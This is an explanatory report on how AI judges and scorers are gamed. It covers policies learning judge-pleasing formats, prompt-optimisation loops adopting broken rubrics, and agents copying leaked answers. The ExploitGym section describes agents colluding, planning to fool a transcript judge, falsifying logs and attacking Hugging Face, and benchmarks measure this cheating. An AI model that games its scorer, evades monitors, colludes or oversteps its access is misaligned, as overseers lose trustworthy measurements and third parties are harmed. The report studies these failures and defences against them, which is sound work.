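Developers often check one judge against another, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose two judges give the same verdict on 90% of ordinary answers, and both would accept a certain kind of refusal that makes up one answer in 10,000. A test on 1,000 ordinary answers will show about 90% agreement and will probably contain no such refusal. If training then leads the model to give only that refusal, the judges will agree on every answer, even though all the answers are useless.

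Judges can also share less dramatic errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b did. But both judges made the different kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. If so, a stronger judge would make fewer mistakes than a weaker one, but on the same sorts of answer.

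### Transfer when the right answers are known

The Meta and Yale researchers had to discover the failure by reading outputs, because their gold standard was also a model. In Zhou's experiment, a program could check every answer. A Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics, and Zhou then showed its wrong answers from before and after training to judges not used in training.

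| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

The Llama judge seems to have been the hardest to fool, but by the end it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Before training, it accepted correct answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Afterwards the gap was only 8 points, because it had also begun to reject more correct answers.

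After training, the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted the wrong answer on 255 questions where they had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the policy's answer before training, so training had produced new mistakes as well as collecting ones the judges already shared.

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Let *s* stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that judge *i* accepts it, which never falls as *s* rises. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, the share of wrong answers that all of them accept is

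average of *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × *q*₃(*s*) over all wrong answers

If three judges are all more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks plausible, the chance that all three accept it is at least the product of their separate false-positive rates. Suppose half of the wrong answers look implausible and each judge accepts 10% of them, while the other half look plausible and each judge accepts 90%, with the judges erring independently within each half. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Three unrelated judges with that rate would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 72.9%. No voting rule will stop this if an extra vote in favour can only help an answer, because the policy is making its answers more plausible and all the judges respond to plausibility.

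Training directly against a panel made the problem worse. When the reward required all three judges to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, while the policy's true accuracy did not change. An outside judge is therefore a weak check on a panel if it assesses answers the same way.

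Zhou's remedy of making the judge commit to its own answer first worked, but it doesn't carry over easily to open-ended tasks. Arena-Hard's instructions for the difficult prompts already tell the judge to write its own answer before reading the others, and the pairwise policy still won 86% of the time on those prompts. In mathematics the judge can reject any answer that doesn't match its own, but good essays differ from one another, so the judge has to decide which differences matter, and the policy can influence that decision. Zhou leaves the extension to open-ended tasks for future work.

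### An accidental case

A small policy can also fool a much stronger judge that has the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an accidental case from 16 training runs with four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3 4B trained on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference answers. After about 400 steps, the model's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a different set of questions, jumped from about 5% to 95%.

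Su checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Five repeated gradings averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so random error does not explain the inflated score. The post does not explain why the training log shows 95% instead, but neither figure reflects what the model knew. The policy had adopted headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented context.

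To test whether formatting was responsible, Su prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each model's answers in a structured format without changing their content. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. On HotpotQA, the exploiting model's score fell by 4 points, which fits Su's view that it had already learned the format the judge scored highest. But on SimpleQA its score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the untrained model's. GPT-4o can answer many of the questions itself and may have corrected some answers as it rewrote them. Counting the reference answers again after the rewriting could have ruled this out.

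Su then replaced the long grading prompt, which had many worked examples, with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing. Many later runs showed no exploitation, which is encouraging, although 15 of the original 16 runs had shown none either.

### Do reasoning judges make better rewards?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a later study, reached a different conclusion from the Meta and Yale researchers. It used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). In this method, the policy writes new answers during training and learns to make those the judge prefers more probable than those it rejects. Policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict usually sustained higher quality, as rated by a gold model, than policies trained with judges that reasoned first.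 Larger verdict-only judges also led to better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, while size made less difference for reasoning judges.

The two results may not conflict. The reasoning judges in the later study were trained with GRPO, and the Meta and Yale judges trained with GRPO alone also failed. Only the Meta and Yale judges that had first learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning produced high gold scores. The training methods also differ, and a policy may need a long run to find an elaborate trick, since the Llama policy's rapid rise began only after at least 700 steps. Both studies measure success with a gold model, so a higher score in either could come from better answers or from a weakness that the judge and the gold model share.

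*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that a version of a judge from earlier in its training sometimes produced better policies than the finished judge. To choose between judges, a developer therefore has to train a policy on each one long enough for exploits to appear, then have people read what the policies write.

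## Gaming a judge without training: self-improvement loops

The policies in the previous sections learned to fool their judges through weight updates. A system with fixed weights can do the same by revising its work in response to scores. In a self-improvement loop, the system writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the system revises either the draft or its own instructions. Many loops keep a revision only if it scores higher than the previous version. A judge's mistake affects only one essay if the loop is revising that essay, but it affects every later answer if the loop is revising a shared prompt.

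### How keeping the best score inflates it

Scores in a self-improvement loop can rise even if the judge is unbiased and the system never improves. Suppose every version of a prompt has exactly a 70% chance of passing any test case, and the loop scores each version on 20 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Some versions score higher by luck, so the winner's score rises, on average, with the number of versions the loop tries.

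| Versions tried | Winner's average score | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 16 | 87% | 70% |
| 64 | 92% | 70% |

With 320 test cases instead of 20, trying 16 versions would inflate the score by only four or five points. The table assumes that the versions pass or fail independently, but real rewrites of one prompt tend to fail the same cases, which reduces the inflation.

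*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint even if every estimate is unbiased. A 2007 correction to the paper's figures confirms that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the inflation in real loops. In each round, Qwen models received their current instructions and four failures, then wrote four rewrites of the instructions. The loop kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current version. A program scored the answers, so AI judge errors did not contribute to the inflation. After up to 20 rounds, the loops' own scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused items when the loops selected rewrites using 16 items, and 1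 to 5 points higher when they used 256.

The inflation can hide a complete lack of progress. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that already worked well, loops with 16 items showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as requiring a statistically significant gain, did not improve the final instructions.

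Scoring the winner on new cases exposes inflation caused by luck, but not inflation caused by a trick that also fools the judge on those cases. Selection alone can find such a trick. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the quality of the chosen answers rose and then fell as a reward model chose among more candidates, as in the 2022 work on reward-model overoptimisation.

Choosing answers by a judge's scores can also help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), AI judges chose among sampled answers to open-ended questions. The chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judges had four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when they had 40. The grader was gpt-oss-120b, the model that accepted invented refusals in the Meta and Yale experiment, so some of this gain could come from errors that the judges and the grader share.

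### Revising essays for a model's approval

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what they call in-context reward hacking, which happens within a single conversation. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had one model act as both judge and author, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. This produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

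The researchers recruited 23 people with a humanities background to score the essays by the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions. They also had the same model score each version without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge rated the revised essays much higher than people did, although the two had scored the originals similarly. People's ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising.

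Three conditions affected the size of the gap:

- **Shared history:** The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, it was no longer statistically significant.
- **Length of the history:** Sharing three earlier rounds produced a larger gap than sharing one.
- **Model:** The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people's ratings of its later essays rose. With only two models, this is weak evidence about capability in general.

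Keeping only the essays that happened to score well cannot explain the gap, because the author replaced the essay every round whether or not the score had improved. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share misconceptions about good writing, so the revisions move towards text that both overrate. But when GPT-3.5 saw the essays without the conversation, its scores stayed close to people's, so the revised essays alone did not inflate its scores. The judge may instead have given higher scores because it could see that the author had followed its advice.

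One published sequence of rewrites is consistent with this. The judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection. In the second rewrite, GPT-3.5 reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. GPT-3.5 then returned the same essay unchanged, and the details score fell from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores was also noise.

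*Review Arcade* (2026) had models rewrite research papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. Superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of the papers. This shows that scores can rise without new research, but the study did not test whether human reviewers would also have preferred the edited versions.

### A self-improving system at work

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running loops that rewrote prompts for systems that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. The systems had ten test suites with 9 to 100 cases each, and every model came from one developer's 2026 family. Wahi counts eleven failures in four classes but lists twelve.

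| Class | Failures listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | 4 | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded errors |
| Testing program and metrics | 3 | A program replaced missing scores with a default score |
| Wrong reference labels | 2 | An import bug labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses |
| Reward hacking | 3 | Agents copied the expected answers from saved files |

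The loop made several of these mistakes worse by acting on them. In one early run, the optimizer, a model that rewrites prompts, replaced the code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, so the testing program filled in a 3 for everything. Those 3s had an average error of 0.92 against the reference scores, slightly lower than the 0.96 for the judge's real ratings, so the loop adopted the broken prompt. In another run, the wrong tax label made correct answers look like failures, so the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt.

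In the clearest case of gaming, an AI judge checked whether a system's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's, and it favoured explanations that used certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects. *PrefPO* (2026) reports similar "prompt hacking" by other optimizers, whose prompts satisfied the target metric but lowered answer quality in ways the metric did not measure.

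### The leaked answers and the impossible case

In early runs, agents could open files in a workspace that still held results from previous tests. Some found the expected answer to their current case there and copied it word for word, which raised their scores without exploiting the judge's opinions. On the commercial contract suite, agents passed all 47 cases. When Wahi removed the file tools and the saved results, the pass rate fell to 68.1% (32 of 47). Five other suites also had perfect scores with the leak, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without it.

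One test case revealed that the agents were gaming the evaluation. Its reference answer mistakenly required them to report a full stop in an ordinary preamble as a fatal violation of the contract rules. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so an honest system could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases.

Even a flawless judge would have passed the copied answers, because they matched the references. The problem was that the environment leaked the answers. Closing every leak would not have removed the explanation judge's bias toward standard terms. The comparison may slightly overstate how much the copied answers helped, because removing the tools caused a separate problem. In one clean baseline, agents kept trying to open a reference file they could no longer reach, and four cases timed out.

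Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had already built whole benchmarks this way in *ImpossibleBench*, by altering software tests to contradict the written instructions. A test might require a function to return 3, for example, when the instructions imply 2. Since no honest solution can pass, the pass rate measures cheating directly. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% in the corresponding version based on shorter programming problems. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also made them worse at the original tasks.

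*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a related method, which is to hide random values in files that an honest agent has no reason to open. If the agent's output contains one of these values, the agent has read a file it should not have.

Neither method catches everything. An agent that cheats selectively could fail the impossible case and still copy the other answers. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), recommends treating a pass on an impossible case as a reason to investigate, because a badly written case or a bug in the scorer could also cause it. Developers should also leave impossible cases out of the quality score, since a system should not earn points for passing them.

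### A judge that matched its tuning set

One loop was meant to improve the code judge itself by rewriting its prompt to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. The judge reached 80% exact agreement on the subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code directories.

If the subset had 15 directories, the judge matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Wahi elsewhere says the subset had ten cases, which would make the figure for the rest 45%.) A score on 15 directories would normally vary by about 13 points by chance, so choosing the prompt that scored best on them could easily have inflated the 80%.

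The source of the labels changed too. Senior engineers had scored 15 directories, and a model had labelled the other 39 after being tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model. The drop could reflect a judge that had adapted to a few examples, errors in the labelling model's scores, or both.

Rewriting the rubric did not help on the full set. Agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% after four rounds of changes. It rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi treats that requirement as the one change that worked, but it produced only three more matches than the original prompt on 54 directories.

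### Fixed checks around the judge

Wahi's remedy is to let an AI judge advise on changes to a prompt but not overrule fixed checks. In the resulting system, called PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, and an AI judge called the Teacher reviews the draft. None of them can open files or apply the change. A coordinating agent does that, under five layers of protection:

1. The tested system runs in a sealed workspace without saved answers.
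2. The models that propose and review changes start each round with no memory of earlier rounds, and see only the training cases.
3. A program rejects any change that adds too many examples or edits, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format.
4. In suites with at least 20 cases, some cases stay hidden from those models, which reveals whether a change helps beyond the training cases.
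5. Impossible cases trigger an investigation if the system passes them.

The program's rejection stands even if the Teacher approves the change. After applying a change, the coordinating agent runs the training cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The evidence is 13 rejected or reversed changes in about 50 rounds. Six lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Of the other seven, three told the system to use files or commands, two added too many examples, one contained the placeholder rubric, and one involved a pass on the impossible case.

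These numbers are evidence that the checks sometimes stop bad changes, but they don't measure how much the checks improve the final system. Wahi did not run the same loops without the checks or count the good changes that the checks rejected. Two rejections may have resulted from inconsistent rules, because the drafting model had permission to add three examples while the program allowed only one. The placeholder rubric is also a doubtful success for the checks, since Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop adopted it and only a person noticed. Most results come from single runs, and Wahi could not release the system for others to test.

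The best evidence that improvements carried over to unseen cases comes from the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be coincidence, but the second gain is only two cases, and rerunning a test unchanged often moved the result by one case. No check rejected anything in the 100-case run.

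The checks also don't directly guard against the trick with standard terms. A short instruction to use certain words breaks no format rule and mentions no files, and hidden cases would show the same false improvement if the same judge graded them. Wahi points out in a follow-up that new cases and a new judge detect different problems, so a loop needs both. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 unused items removed the average inflation from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. In a loop with an AI judge, people would have to grade those items to find out whether the gain was real.

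## Agents that target their scorer: GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitGym and tests of cheating

Training and revision loops find a judge's errors by trial and selection, but an agent with tools can look for its scorer, work out how it grades, and act on what it finds. Records of agents' commands and written reasoning show that some agents now do this deliberately. Most of the scorers they targeted were programs, so these cases are only partly evidence about AI judges. But evaluators often use an AI judge to decide whether a run counts as cheating.

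### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that the models METR caught exploiting its tests showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. A year later, cheating was frequent enough to make a measurement unreliable.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code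 that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

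The same runs can give such different results because the success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It passes three and fails three without cheating, and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length would then be beyond the model's 50% time horizon, at it, or within it, respectively.

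METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve tasks it may never have tried to solve honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and gives a horizon many times longer than the longest tasks in the suite. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, presumably because Sol had cheated in every run. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

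The estimates also depend on how many cheating attempts METR caught, since an undetected one counts as an ordinary success however METR treats those it detects. METR does not explain in its post how it identified cheating or whether a model read the transcripts. On at least some tasks, the scorer was a program that ran hidden tests. The measurement therefore shows that an agent can exploit such programs, but gives no evidence of how well an AI judge would have resisted or detected the same behaviour.

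The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses a language model to detect cheating. The model reads each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, then labels both the whole run and the individual steps. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

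*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files as ways to detect cheating on programming problems. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder because the same act, such as looking up a published solution, can be good practice at work but cheating in an exam.

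### The judge that ExploitGym did not have

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each task names a software vulnerability that the agent must exploit to obtain a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and shared ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

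These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. As they understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and no model read the transcripts, so this report classes the scorer as a program.

The agents, however, had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without the specified vulnerability. They had also read in their instructions that other approaches would fail.

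This mistaken belief explains why the agents kept studying a scorer they could already have beaten. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they treated the flag as useless until they could make it look honestly earned, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the judge they imagined. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the judge to notice when it first appeared.

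The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the aim as obtaining a benchmark solution. METR found that learning how to trick the scorer was probably the more important motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

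Many of them may have been right, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. These targets are accidental versions of the impossible test cases that Wahi plants deliberately. METR thinks that having an impossible task drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that running many agents at once, some with budgets for several days, made large joint projects possible.

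The incident shows that agents expecting an AI judge may try to deceive it instead of working honestly. Whether the deception would have worked is unclear, because no such judge existed. By July 13, the end of the period METR examined, the agents had not found a general way past the checks they expected. Early on July 12, many runs had stopped abruptly, including those of the attack's main coordinators, for reasons METR could not establish.

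### What the agents' reasoning shows about intent

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Before acting, many of the agents described the scorer, the rules they thought it followed and how they planned to exploit it. From the finished answers alone, the investigators could not have told whether an exploit was planned or a habit from training.

A classifier flagged at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with transcripts, and about 50% under looser criteria. One agent wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to trick the automated scorer, never people. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, even though a judge with the full transcript could have read it. METR is unsure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid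 training on this reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it.

The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Their reasoning showed two motives: a belief that the attack would help the group's research into cheating, and a general inclination to help their "peers".

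The second motive makes it harder to explain the behavior as each agent pursuing its own reward. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information about the scorer. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that the gaming was deliberate, but weaker evidence about what training had taught the agents to want, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

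### How far the investigation can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models whose behaviour they were investigating.

Sol made errors that a favourable bias could explain. METR reports that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it said the first agent might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Sol also overlooked a large amount of data when making an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they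 are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The transcripts are not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI also had considerable influence over the scope. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of raw reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

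The investigators themselves criticize these terms. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected their judgment when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. The June measurement of Sol had similar terms, since OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public against relying on such an evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

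### Planting an opportunity to cheat

Both of these cases came from tests of skill, in which the cheating was a surprise. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, set out to measure cheating itself. Their benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has ten categories of task. Most place the agent in an environment with three elements:

- a task whose context implies that the agent should do its own work
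- a clue that leads to forbidden material
- a defined act that counts as cheating

In the biology category, for example, the agent designs a protein for a manager who will assess its abilities. An old log file shows where a colleague's accepted designs are stored. Reading the log is legitimate exploration, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating, even if the agent reads only the first line and never uses it. Most prompts do not mention the forbidden material, because an explicit ban would make this a test of following instructions.

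CheatBench uses both kinds of scorer. While the agent works, a checker shows whether its answer passes. The checker is usually a program, but in creative writing a language model compares the agent's text with another candidate's. Afterwards, either an AI judge reads the whole interaction or a classifier examines a log of events to decide whether the agent tried to cheat. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, CheatBench instead measures how far a model's probability estimates shift towards a user's stated opinion or interest. The overall rate is the plain average of the ten categories, five of which appear here.

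| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Biology | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 35% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 70% | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 95% | 94% | 34% | 53% |
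| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 15% |

The first published results had a narrower range, from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). The later version added Claude Opus 5.5, which has by far the lowest rate, 11%. More than half of that comes from mathematical research.

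These percentages describe what agents do when honest work keeps failing and a shortcut is available, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. In several environments, the task looks possible but an honest agent cannot pass. The protein checker accepts only the planted designs, a jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces, and a drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

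One of their transcripts is unusually clear evidence of a deliberate choice. Claude Opus 5 found the colleague's file after the checker had rejected seven of its protein designs. The summary of its reasoning includes the statement that it should not look at or copy the work, but its next command read the file.

Suspecting a test did not seem to deter agents either. They cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they expressed suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This does not mean that suspicion makes agents cheat, because an agent has to find the clue before it can cheat, and usually before it can suspect a trap.

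Skill at searching matters in the same way. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the clues than newer agents did. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, so better searching explains only part of the difference in how often agents used them.

### Why one model gets several rates

Changing one sentence in the prompt can change how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which agents could consult a chess engine they were not supposed to use. The original prompt described the task as a test of the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When the researchers changed this to a test of chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but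 Astra's drop is too large to be chance.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs on average with its developer's own harness and in 96.6% with a general one. For GPT-6 Astra the two averages were almost equal, at 51.7% and 49.2%, although its rates in individual categories moved by up to 40 points. (These averages leave out sycophancy.)

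Evaluators also differ in what they count as cheating. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward hacking test. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. CheatBench has no comparable task, because its agents mostly cheat by reading something.

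Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates for three models that CheatBench also tested.

| Agent | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Both tests clearly separate Claude Opus 5.5 from the other two models, but which of those two cheats more depends on the test. Gray Swan's lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 47% on CheatBench, because both the model and the test are different.

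It is unclear whether a program or an AI judge assigns Gray Swan's labels, or how many runs each rate covers. Five repetitions of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and 0.8% of that is exactly one run, but 62.8% is 78.5 runs, so the calculation must be more complicated. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models had some of the worst results for reward hacking.

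A rate near zero could also mean that an agent has become better at recognising tests or hiding its cheating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, and found it better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, in case training had taught that model to avoid detection. The 0.8% rate is therefore weaker evidence about unmonitored work than it would be for a model that could not tell such work from a test. This does not show that the rate is wrong, and suspicion of a test was not associated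 with less cheating on CheatBench.

### What telling agents not to cheat achieves

Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to their prompts, either an instruction for the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or the words "Don't cheat!" The table gives average scores over the ten categories, with chess as the only board game.

| Agent | No reminder | "Do your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
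|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A brief reminder almost eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more after the first reminder, mainly because its rate in knowledge work rose from 40% to 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 still opened the planted proofs in 60% of mathematics runs after being told not to cheat. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's designers, says that such guardrails can work well because developers have made models very likely to follow instructions. He warns that imprecise wording can have unintended effects and that more capable models may find ways around the restrictions.

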